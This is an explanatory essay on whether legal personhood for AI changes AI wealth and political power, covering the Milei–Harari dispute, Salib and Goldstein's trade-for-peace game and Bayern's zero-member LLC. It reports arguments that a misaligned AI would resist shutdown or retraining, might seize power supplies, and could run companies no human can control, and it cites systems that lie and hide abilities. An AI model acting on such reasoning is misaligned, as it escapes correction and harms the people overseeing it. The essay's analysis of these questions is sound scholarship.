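# Whether formal legal personhood matters for AI economic and political power

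## What legal personhood is and what the dispute is about

Legal personhood is the status that lets a human being or an organisation hold rights and owe duties in its own name. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari disagreed about whether to grant it to businesses run by artificial intelligence. Harari warned in a *Financial Times* column, quoted at length in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), that personhood would give AI systems access to finance and politics. Ten days later, Milei argued in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that it would make such businesses subject to the law.

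Both men assume that legal personhood greatly affects how much wealth and influence AI systems come to hold. Some lawyers doubt that. Deciding who is right requires examining each part of the legal status separately.

### A bundle of separate capacities

Lawyers often describe legal personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, lists the usual contents in *AI and the Law* (2025): a legal person can own property, make contracts, acquire rights, owe obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies typically have further features that help them build up wealth. A company can outlive its members, so their deaths don't break up what it has accumulated. Its owners usually have limited liability, which means they don't have to pay its debts from their own assets. It also has asset partitioning, which legally separates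 the assets of a company or trust from those of its owners or managers, so that each has its own creditors.

Suppose a woman owns a bakery company. If she falls behind on her mortgage, the bank may be able to seize her shares in the bakery, but it cannot take the ovens. If the bakery fails, the flour supplier cannot take her house. Limited liability protects the house, while asset partitioning also protects the ovens, so the supplier can give the bakery credit without looking into her private debts. Milei's statement similarly describes personhood as allowing an organisation "to have a net worth".

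A legal person can have some of these capacities without the others. A child can own a house but normally cannot sign a contract or start a lawsuit without a guardian, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor note in *AI as Legal Persons*. An American general partnership can hold property while its partners remain liable for its debts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) gives the example of Ecuador's constitution, which grants nature rights but no duties. Chesterman doubts that the reverse, duties without rights, would be of much use for AI systems, because a system could not pay damages unless it could own property. A legislature that wanted AI systems to bear only liability would therefore probably have to let them own property too.

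Scholars disagree about how many rights and duties make something a legal person. On what Novelli and colleagues call the singularist view, a single right or duty is enough, so animal protection laws would already make animals legal persons. On the cluster view, a person needs a large set of legal roles, and the adult human is the standard case. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, finds in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that American law has never had a single definition of a person. For AI power, the choice of definition matters less than which capacities a statute grants. For example, a law that gave AI systems only a right not to be deleted might make them legal persons, but it would not give them the right to own money.

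*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) builds on that flexibility and proposes a bundle of obligations tailored to each kind of entity. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) is more critical of tailored status, and calls schemes that give AI systems a few tightly limited capacities "another route to incoherence". But children and companies have long had partial bundles of rights and duties, so anyone making this objection needs to identify which particular combination fails.

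Legal persons are either natural persons, who are human beings, or juristic persons, such as companies. Humans have the status because they are human, and companies have it because a state grants it. The two groups share some rights and duties but not all. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, remarks in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that nobody thinks two corporations can marry or two humans can merge.

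Constitutional rights are a separate matter. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, deliberately uses a "thin" idea of personhood, meaning enough legal recognition to own property, make contracts, sue, or hold shares. He treats whether the holder also has constitutional rights as a question of constitutional interpretation, unrelated to his argument. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank opposed to AI personhood, Brakel (2026) likewise distinguishes the thin personhood of companies and rivers from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes the vote and free speech. The distinction is somewhat less clear for American companies. Chesterman observes that the United States has arguably given corporations more constitutional protection than any other country, though it still denies them the right against self-incrimination.

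Each of those protections needed its own legal decision. So if AI-run companies could own assets, hire staff and donate to political campaigns, as Harari supposes, the donations would require election law to allow them, as well as the capacity to own money.

### Three cases that public debate runs together

"Legal personhood for AI" can describe different arrangements. In the strict sense, AI personhood means that the law makes an AI system itself a legal person. An AI-directed company is an ordinary or special company whose decisions are made by an AI system. The company is the legal person, and it owns or rents the software. Software can also control assets without a legal entity, for instance by holding the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

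The Argentine debate mixes up AI personhood and AI-directed companies. Milei's bill concerns companies. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could do business through AI agents without any employees and would have to put the word "Automated" in its name. Yet in late September, when the text was still a bill, the news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) that it grants legal personality to artificial intelligence. Even one of Milei's sentences circulates in two versions. He defends legal personality for "an AI company" in the presidency's English text, but for "AI agents" in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's company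 regulator, complained in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press coverage went further than the bill, and said that AI is "not yet" a subject of law in Argentina.

Suppose an AI system earns $100,000 by translating documents. Today, the money ordinarily belongs to whoever uses the system. The leading American summary of agency law, which Bayern quotes, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Other arrangements can change who holds title to the assets (legally owns them), who can take them away, and who can go to court.

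| | Who holds title to the $100,000? | Who can take it away? | Who can go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI personhood | The AI system | The system's creditors and the tax authority; an owner too, if the law lets the system have one | The AI system, and anyone with a claim against it |
| AI-directed company | The company | The company's creditors and the tax authority; its members, if it has any, by paying out the profits | The company, and anyone with a claim against it |
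| Software with no entity | A human or firm behind the software, if a court can find one; otherwise unsettled | On paper, that human's or firm's creditors; in practice, whoever can get hold of the key | That human or firm, and anyone with a claim against them; the software cannot sue |

An AI person's independence would depend partly on whether it had an owner. *AI and the Law* raises the possibility that AI persons would need human or corporate owners, much as companies have shareholders. Such an owner could presumably take the $100,000 as a dividend, leaving the AI system about as independent as a subsidiary. An AI person without an owner would keep its earnings, less its taxes and debts.

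An AI system that directs a company has de facto control, meaning it can decide what happens to assets without holding legal title to them. It might choose the clients, set the prices and spend the revenue. The company's members can normally end this control by changing the company's rules or switching to another system. Bayern argues that American law already allows the last member to withdraw and leave a program in charge. If courts accept that argument, such a company would have no members who could remove the system.

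When software has no legal entity, both sides of a transaction can have trouble enforcing it. A client who paid for a botched translation might win a judgment against the firm that deployed the system and still get nothing from the system's wallet, because a court order does not provide the wallet's key. The system, in turn, cannot sue a client who refuses to pay. But it can still control money. Bayern wrote in 2014 that Bitcoin allows a program, even a computer virus, to control significant wealth "in its own right" in a functional sense.

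The law has not settled how to treat an AI agent that acts for nobody. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registry for AI agents, reports that current doctrine traces harm to a principal, the person for whom an agent acts and against whom a victim can claim. The paper leaves open whether the law should recognise an agent as a person when it has no principal, either because someone designed it that way or because it has outlived or become detached from its principal. Under the proposed registry, such an agent could not act wherever a credential was required. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* instead treats the ownerless agent as a reason to give some AI systems obligations of their own.

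### Whose power, and power over what

Economic power is control over resources and over what others can earn. The $100,000 gives whoever controls it a little. A translation service cheap enough to set the going rate for every human translator in a city has much more, regardless of whose name is on the bank account. Political power is influence on public decisions. Money can buy some of this influence through lobbying or campaign donations, but influence can also come from a persuasive argument, a well-chosen lawsuit, or a ministry's dependence on one supplier.

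It also matters who benefits. If the translation system works for a company whose one human owner pays herself the profits each month, the power is hers even if the system makes every commercial decision. Now suppose that nobody can withdraw the profits or replace the system, and that it spends the money on computing capacity to win more contracts, then on a lobbyist to keep courts open to machine translation. The system is then using power for its own ends, in the sense that its decisions steer the money towards goals that no human with authority over it chose or can change, whether or not it is conscious or has desires.

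Critics of personhood tend to raise both worries together. Harari fears AI systems acting for themselves. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, worries about humans who "hide behind synthetic fronts", and Brakel describes a firm that sets up an AI entity, lets it take risks the firm would not take openly, and allows it to fail. In these last two cases, humans gain. The same law could even increase one kind of power while reducing the other. If AI personhood moved title to the $100,000 from the owner to the system, the owner would lose the money but might gain protection from the system's debts.

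### Acceleration, redundancy and brake

The debate involves three claims about the effect of personhood. The acceleration claim is that personhood would make AI systems richer and more influential more quickly. Harari's column is the best-known statement of this claim, though it discusses companies as much as AI systems themselves.

The redundancy claim is that AI systems can already get the same power without personhood. Chesterman points out that programs already conclude trades and negotiate contracts without being persons. But they act on behalf of a human or a company that keeps the proceeds, so his point shows only that owners can grow rich through AI systems under present law. Bayern makes the stronger claim that existing company statutes let software own property and make contracts, for practical purposes, without acting for any existing person. Personhood would be redundant for power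 that an AI system uses for its own ends only if something like Bayern's claim is true.

The brake claim is that personhood would slow AI power because legal persons have duties and can be penalized. Milei makes this argument about companies, whose assets a court could seize, while Vítolo makes it about AI itself, which he proposes to regulate by making it a legal person.

The strongest versions of the acceleration and redundancy claims contradict each other, because if AI systems can already get all the same power without personhood, granting it can't speed anything up. But both claims can be partly true, because personhood is a bundle of legal abilities and each claim can apply to different ones. Companies may already supply the ability to own and to contract, while AI personhood might add something no company can, such as letting a system sue its own developer for taking its earnings.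 Redundancy would then hold for most commercial activity and acceleration for the rest, which could be small or could be the part that matters most.

Acceleration and brake are rival predictions about personhood's net effect on AI power, so they cannot both be right about the same AI system and the same kind of power. But both mechanisms can operate at once. Milei himself expects personhood to help AI businesses grow and to expose them to the courts. It seems quite possible that a registered, tax-paying AI system would get rich faster but find it harder to buy political influence unnoticed. In that case, the acceleration prediction would be right about economic power and the brake prediction about political power.

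The claims that personhood is redundant and that it would act as a brake on AI power are consistent in theory but hard to combine in practice. If AI systems can already get power without personhood, it brings them only filings, taxes and fines, and it is hard to see why anyone would take it up. An AI system, or the people who profit from it, would stay with the company or wallet that already works, and the duties would fall only on those the state could compel to register. A legislature could attract the rest by offering an advantage that existing arrangements lack, but personhood would then add to AI power, and the redundancy claim would no longer be entirely true.

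## The argument that personhood would speed AI wealth

The best-known advocates of the acceleration claim have made it in short opinion pieces, which leave out some steps of the argument. In The Hill's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), Josh Harlan worries less about AI systems escaping human control than about their quietly gaining rights to own property, make contracts and hold financial assets, until humans cannot easily challenge them as an economic force. Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, an Italian version of his *Financial Times* column, expects AI-run firms to gain access to finance and politics and to cut costs by exploiting legal loopholes. In a post that La Nación reproduced, he acknowledged that such firms "could generate enormous new wealth". Brakel adds that a developer can copy an AI system thousands or millions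 of times overnight, while a conventional company moves only as fast as the humans who direct it.

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Personhood would give AI systems secure ownership of what they earn.
2. AI systems do not die, consume little and can multiply by copying, so they would save and compound more than humans do.
3. Nothing else gives AI systems these advantages at a comparable speed.
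4. So personhood would shift wealth from humans to AI systems.

Premises 1 and 4 are close to what Harlan and Harari wrote. The point about copying in premise 2 comes from Brakel, though he uses it mainly to argue against giving AI systems votes and free speech, not to predict who will get rich. The argument also needs premise 3 to answer the redundancy claim.

### Secure ownership

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write that under present law an AI system can't keep its earnings or sue a customer who refuses to pay, and that its owner can delete it or forbid it to deal with anyone else. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, favour AI rights, but their account of present law supports premise 1.

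The right to own property alone would not solve this problem. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system would also need contract rights, to collect what others owe it, and tort rights, to sue over wrongful harm. Without these, anyone who could lawfully destroy the system could dictate terms to it. Their historical example is the Portuguese Inquisition. Jewish merchants could own property, but the Inquisition's officers singled out the richest of them to extort their wealth by threatening prosecution.

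Premise 1 is therefore plausible if personhood gives AI systems all three rights and no owner is entitled to their profits. Even then, a government could tax AI systems so heavily that owning property meant little. Salib and Goldstein think this is unlikely because few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants that heavily, even though they mostly cannot vote either, and a government that did would lose the benefits of trading with them.

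### Fifty years of compounding

Premise 2 is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose a $1 million fund earns 5% a year after inflation. If its owner spends nothing, it grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years. If the owner spends 4% of the capital each year, it grows by 1% a year and reaches about $1.6 million. Spending accounts for the whole sevenfold difference. A long life widens the gap. After 100 years, the first fund would hold about $131 million and the second about $2.7 million.

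Humans and their heirs have to spend money on living costs, so they tend to end up nearer the lower figure. An AI system that needed almost nothing could stay near the higher one. But this growth comes from saving and lifespan, and doesn't require the AI system to be a legal person. Personhood changes who owns the wealth. A perpetual trust, which holds assets with no end date, also reaches $11.5 million if it pays nothing out, as does a company that keeps all its earnings.

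Investment skill works the same way. An AI system that could earn 8% a year would turn $1 million into about $47 million over 50 years. A human who hired that system to manage her savings would get the same result, minus the fee.

Who owns capital can still affect its growth indirectly. Shareholders usually want dividends at some point, and the beneficiaries of a trust want to be paid. If personhood moved capital from owners who spend 4% a year to owners who spend nothing, that capital would grow faster. This is probably the best version of premise 2, but it rests on a guess about what AI systems would do with money. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Such a system might save for decades to search on a larger scale later. It might equally spend every dollar on computing time now, consuming more than any human would.

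### Running costs, obsolescence and copies

Even a system with no expensive goals has to pay for chips and electricity. These costs are closer to a fixed amount than to a percentage of capital, so they matter less the richer the system is. The table applies different levels of spending to the same $1 million earning 5%.

| Yearly spending | Value after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $11.5 million |
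| 4% of capital | $1.6 million |
| $40,000 | $3.1 million |
| $50,000 | $1 million |
| $60,000 | Nothing; the money runs out in the 37th year |

Running costs of $60,000 would be trivial for a system with $100 million but would eventually bankrupt one with $1 million and no other income. Whether an AI "consumes little" therefore depends on its running costs relative to its wealth, and a newly recognised AI person with no capital would start with costs greater than its wealth.

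An AI with legal personhood would have to earn its first money by working, and its work would lose value quickly. Suppose the translation system from the earlier example costs 8 cents a page to run and charges 10 cents, and a newer model does the same page for 1 cent. The older system loses its clients unless it charges less than its own costs. Cheaper chips would lower those costs, but they would lower its competitors' costs too.

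Developers already retire models for this sort of reason. Brakel mentions the "Save 4o" campaign of early 2026, in which some users said OpenAI's replacement of its 4o model violated the older system's rights. He also mentions a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that more than a hundred people attended. Personhood might let a retired model pay for its own hosting and so continue to exist, but it would not create demand for the model's work. The model could try to upgrade itself, but Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to do so unsupervised, on safety grounds. Under their rule, many old systems would have to rely on whatever savings they had.

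If an AI system with $1 million makes a thousand copies of itself, the group still has only $1 million and must pay to run every copy. Each copy adds to the group's wealth only if it earns more than it costs to run. When many parties can copy similar systems, the price of the work tends to fall towards that cost. A group that copied itself early, before prices fell, could still make a great deal of money. Its members might also pool their savings. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best thought of as a single decision-maker.

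Premise 2 therefore fits AI systems that get their income from capital much better than those that get it from wages. The acceleration claim would be stronger if its advocates explained how AI systems would acquire their first large fortune.

### Whether AI systems need personhood to do this

Harlan's own illustration casts doubt on premise 3. The Hill takes it from the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt, who wrote in 2015 that Uber drivers were parts of a vast automated dispatching machine. Uber's software tells drivers where to go and changes prices to steer them, so it already directs a large workforce without owning anything. The money goes to Uber and its shareholders. Brakel's contrast between fast AI systems and slow companies has a similar problem, because a company that lets an AI system make its decisions no longer has to wait for humans.

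Harari has since given another reason to doubt that legal status matters most. In a talk published in October 2026, which Neely (2026) summarises in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, he observed that a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, concludes that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to money, decisions and permissions, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. On this view, an employer can give an AI system the access that Harari fears in his column by making this connection, without any change in the law.

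So premise 3 is false of wealth that AI systems manage for human owners. It may be true of wealth that an AI system holds for its own ends, where a shareholder or trustee could intervene if the system lacked personhood. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that personhood would shift wealth to AI systems to the extent that existing companies and trusts cannot keep humans from taking it back.

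### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would help AI systems amass wealth and resources. They favour the rights anyway, because they think AI systems with something to lose are less likely to attack humans.

The argument starts from a conflict that its proponents expect under present law. Suppose a company's AI system is partly misaligned, meaning that it has some goals that humans don't want. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner wants to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the owner's side, so the system has to treat them as opponents too.

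Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

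If the AI systems are going to attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If the AI systems are going to be peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI systems. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

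Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, since they already expect to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right would transfer to AI systems some of what humans could gain by exploiting them while they are peaceful. To satisfy both sides, the transfer must give the AI systems more than the 1,000 they get by fighting and leave humans more than the 3,000 they get from peace. If the gain from exploitation were 5,000, humans could hand over 1,500 and keep 3,500, but if it were only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions.

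Contracts create value instead of moving it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and both parties would gain. A court can enforce that sale, whereas a promise never to attack is worthless because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than 5,000, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

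Some evidence from human conflicts supports the general idea. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

The model's figure of 1,667 exchanges depends on leaving out discounting, the tendency to value a gain less the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein remark that including it would in general only mean that more exchanges are needed, but this is true only for very low discount rates. If each exchange is worth 3 and the players discount by more than 0.06% per exchange, the total never reaches 5,000, however long they trade. With one exchange a week, this limit is about 3% a year. More generally, peace is the better choice if the yearly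 gain from trade is larger than the discount rate times the value of a takeover. At a rate of 5%, trade would have to be worth more than $50 billion a year to outweigh a takeover worth $1 trillion. Each side would also discount future gains for the chance that the other attacks first.

The model also fixes the prize for attacking, so a player who attacks ends with the same total of 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. A real AI system could trade for 30 years, keep its earnings and then attack a richer world with better weapons. Salib and Goldstein address this danger separately, conceding that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used its income to become so powerful that it no longer feared humans or gained from trading with them. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on unsupervised self-improvement and on buying weapons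 or political influence. Their case for letting AI systems get rich therefore depends on someone being able to control what those systems buy.

Even in the best case, contract rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because attacking first is still rational if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein see the law partly as a public signal that humans intend to trade.

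### What humans would have to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something that AI systems want. Once AI systems had bought the resources they needed, humans would have to offer their labor. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could still want that labor because of comparative advantage. Hiring someone worse than you at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

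AI systems can copy themselves, so they are more likely to be short of chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, the prime-number system may pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't run on chips. If energy is scarce, humans compete with the system for it, and Salib and Goldstein say the system would then do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve. They think stronger AI systems might remove the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, which is possible but too uncertain to rely on for peace.

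### A shrinking share of a growing economy

A peaceful bargain can still go badly for humans. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the costs of conflict with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better by keeping the peace and dividing the 20% that war would destroy. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from war and humans 8%. Peace would still be better for both, but it would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. If personhood helps AI systems become stronger, it could preserve the peace while steadily worsening the terms for humans.

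Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of Salib and Goldstein's later paper on growth, answers that humans would have a smaller share of a much larger economy. It compares AI systems that cannot keep their earnings to serfs and slaves. Such workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and their owners may keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. The post cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%, and another that energy workers in planned East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

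This explains how personhood could speed AI wealth, which the compounding example does not. If AI systems worked better for themselves than for owners, personhood would create new wealth as well as reassign existing wealth. The argument depends on how closely AI systems resemble serfs, because a landlord could not choose what his serfs wanted, whereas a developer can at least try to train a system to do good work without pay. The post assumes that this training will keep partly failing, citing current systems that lie about what they have done and hide their abilities. It also argues that surveillance and punishment are harder to apply to AI systems than to people. If developers solve the training problem, the growth argument becomes much weaker.

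In the post's example, AI systems consume half of all resources, but humans are still better off once GDP is more than twice what it would otherwise have been. If rights raised annual growth from 2% to 3%, the economy would take about 71 years to reach double its alternative size, or about 36 years if they raised growth to 4%. The example also assumes that the AI share stays at half. If it rose to 90%, the economy would have to be ten times its alternative size for humans to break even.

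Humans could also grow richer while their share of income falls. If an economy grew by 5% a year while the human share of income, initially 100%, shrank by 2% a year, then after 50 years humans would be about four times richer but would receive only 36% of all income. The amount they receive matters most for buying food or medicine, but their share matters more for land and anything else that goes to the highest bidder, which may include political influence. The post proposes taxing large fortunes and redistributing them, whether humans or AI systems hold them. That seems right as economics, but it requires a government that can still impose the tax.

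### Many small firms or a few large owners

Milei expects AI wealth to spread out. In his reply to Harari, published by the Presidencia de la Nación, he argues that AI makes it cheaper to start a business in many fields, so firms should become smaller and more numerous. Legal personality for AI companies could then be the "antidote" to concentration. He adds that capital takes time to build, that demand has to keep pace with supply, and that a company with competitors is always close to becoming irrelevant.

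The acceleration claim is about who controls the wealth, which the number of firms doesn't settle. Cheap entry would probably produce many firms, but one AI system, or copies of it, could run a thousand small companies. Entry is also cheaper in some markets than in others. Anyone can start a translation business on a rented model, but far fewer can build the model or make the chips. If a thousand translation firms compete their profits away, much of the money goes to whoever owns the scarce input. Competition also wouldn't stop the compounding in the earlier example, because 5% is an ordinary return on savings and doesn't require a monopoly.

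Milei's point about time is stronger. He notes that the Industrial Revolution multiplied world output about two-hundredfold over two centuries. That is only about 2.7% a year, slow enough for laws and labour markets to adjust. His point about demand is less convincing. He thinks the economy would stall in a world of haves and have-nots because too few people could afford to buy. But AI systems could also be customers, and the prime-number system would keep buying chips indefinitely.

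Some advocates of AI rights also argue that because developers now own AI systems and their earnings, a handful of companies could collect most of the income if AI does most of the world's work. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal, discusses giving AI agents the right to own themselves and make contracts. A system that owned itself could work for anyone. Windfall Trust doubts, for instance, that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers at Anthropic, but a self-owned model could take the job.

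How much this would weaken the laboratories depends on the terms of release. Laboratories would have little reason to build systems that kept all the profits, so the Windfall Trust post suggests giving them a share of what the systems earn. If the share were large, most of the money would flow back to the same few companies. Self-owned systems would also have to rent chips from someone, and a developer that had trained a million copies to have the same goals might still influence them after giving up ownership. If the share were small, the laboratories would lose power, but much of it would pass to AI systems rather than the public. A legislature worried about the laboratories could instead tax them or break them up without making AI systems legal persons.

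## Companies that an AI system can direct under present law

AI personhood would add most to AI wealth if, in every existing kind of company, some human could take back what an AI system had earned. Shawn Bayern offers the zero-member LLC as a counterexample. Its last owner has left, and its founding contract requires it to follow a program's decisions. His argument is the strongest form of the claim that existing company law makes AI personhood redundant.

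### How to form a company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company whose owners, known as members, largely choose their own rules. They write these into an operating agreement, a private contract about who decides what. To set up a zero-member LLC for the translation system from the earlier example, a founder would follow the four steps that Bayern describes:

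1. The founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever the system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC would then own the $100,000 that the system earned, and there would be no member to collect it as profit.

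Step 2 relies on the principle that a company's founding documents can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own acts. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparative study by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls this algorithm-agreement equivalence. Some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates, and Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the result is enforceable if the operating agreement makes it so. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the operating agreement as definite as necessary.

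He calls step 3 uncontroversial, since an LLC can clearly own equipment and software. In practice, though, a founder using many current AI systems only rents access from the developer and has no model to transfer. The developer could cut off that access, leaving the LLC with money but no AI system to decide how to spend it. A founder could avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and giving the LLC its own copy and computers.

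### Statutory rules on memberless LLCs

Most of the legal dispute is about step 4. More than twenty states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute. Under the Act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule that applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The Act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The official comment also treats the Act's grounds for dissolution as defaults, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. A founder could therefore write an agreement under which the LLC never dissolves for lack of members.

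Some states have their own rules for LLCs without members. New York lets an LLC go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default time limit and allows LLCs to begin without members. North Carolina's legislature removed the state's requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member.

Legislatures had modest purposes in mind. Lawyers form "shelf" LLCs without members so that a client can later take over a ready-made company, and New York's 180-day period gives people time to find a new member after the last one dies or leaves. Bayern accepts that a shelf LLC differs from a company that runs itself, and claims only that the statutory wording covers both. An operating agreement that set New York's "other period" at 500 years would fit the words of the statute, but a judge could reasonably doubt that the legislature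 meant to allow so long a period for finding a new member.

### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer criticised the zero-member LLC in a series of blog posts and then in the *Nevada Law Journal* in 2019. According to Bayern, many of his objections concern definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC exist for 180 days with no members. This suggests that the definition does not itself limit how long an LLC can go without members.

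Partnership lawyers have had a similar argument over whether a partnership must dissolve when only one partner remains. Robert Hillman said it must, because the uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons. Donald Weidner, the act's reporter, replied that this relied too heavily on the definition, since the act has separate articles on how partnerships break up.

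Scherer also argues that the uniform LLC act requires either members or managers to run the company. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC fits one description or the other, even if it has no members. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in ultimate control, but Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

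Scherer quotes a 1934 New York decision that called dissolution a corporation's "utter extinction". The state's highest court reversed that decision a year later. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. During that time it can still sue, and people who are not members may run it. Bayern infers that a program could direct even a dissolved LLC. That seems right, but it would be of limited use to an AI system trying to build a fortune, because winding up is meant to pay the company's debts and close the business.

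Bayern has the stronger argument about the law's wording. The objection based on the law's purpose is harder to answer, because no legislature appears to have chosen to create companies that no human could control.

### How the question would reach a court

Scherer predicts more broadly that courts would find the result absurd and interpret the statutes to avoid it. Bayern agrees that courts should not apply the literal wording when it leads to bad results, but he thinks they would need a better reason to depart from it than the novelty of the arrangement.

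He also expects the question to come up late. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner. They may dislike it, but it is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. If the seller sued, the court would have to decide whether she could take back the house and keep the $350,000. An online service might have completed millions of transactions by then. An LLC does not have to show its operating agreement to the people it trades with, so years could pass before anyone objected.

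The example is a good argument against undoing past sales. It is weaker evidence about the LLC's future, because a court could leave every sale in place and still rule that the LLC had dissolved. An unpaid creditor or a tax authority would have a clearer claim than an offended neighbour, and the founder might too. If the LLC had grown rich, the founder or the founder's heirs could argue that it dissolved when the last member left and that they should receive the surplus.

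Many statutes let a court dissolve a deadlocked LLC when a member sues, but a zero-member LLC has no member to sue, which favours the AI system directing it. The state could still dissolve the company, and Bayern accepts that it would remain subject to regulation and lawsuits like any other.

Bayern adds that company law has often accepted unusual structures. Lawyers once regarded the single-owner company as a loophole, and Vermont now lets one type of LLC use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance. This history makes a hostile ruling less certain, but Vermont's statute does not settle whether all the members can leave. Bayern's argument is still partly a prediction about how judges will rule. He wrote in 2019 that some questions would remain unanswered until people used such companies in practice.

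### Companies whose members cannot act

A founder who doubts that a court would uphold step 4 can keep some members but make them powerless. One way is to form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company then has a member, but no human member. Delaware's corporation statute bars shares held in this circular way from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

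Another way is to make the operating agreement almost impossible to change. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, in which any new decision needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything. The members could regain control only if at least ten of those 20 broke their promise and all the other 980 voted in favour.

Bayern then asks whether a zero-member LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. A court that banned the first but allowed the second would have to explain why it required members who could, in practice, do nothing.

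The difference matters to the AI system because members can have a motive to dissolve the company, while a zero-member LLC has nobody inside it with that motive. If the LLC with 1,000 members became worth $10 million, an equal share would be $10,000, probably much more than each member received for joining. Any member could ask a court to dissolve the company for deadlock. Courts rarely agree, and the founder could have made the members promise not to sue, but somebody would have a reason to try.

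Fewer members may be enough if they sympathise with the project. Bayern suggests four people who promise not to interfere and whose unanimous consent is needed to override the program. One loyal member could then block the other three. This seems the most practical version, since it doesn't depend on the disputed rule about memberless companies. Relying on a single sympathetic member is much less secure, because by default that member can rewrite the agreement and take the money. Bayern says a single-member arrangement gives the system no meaningful new freedom.

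### Recognition in other states and countries

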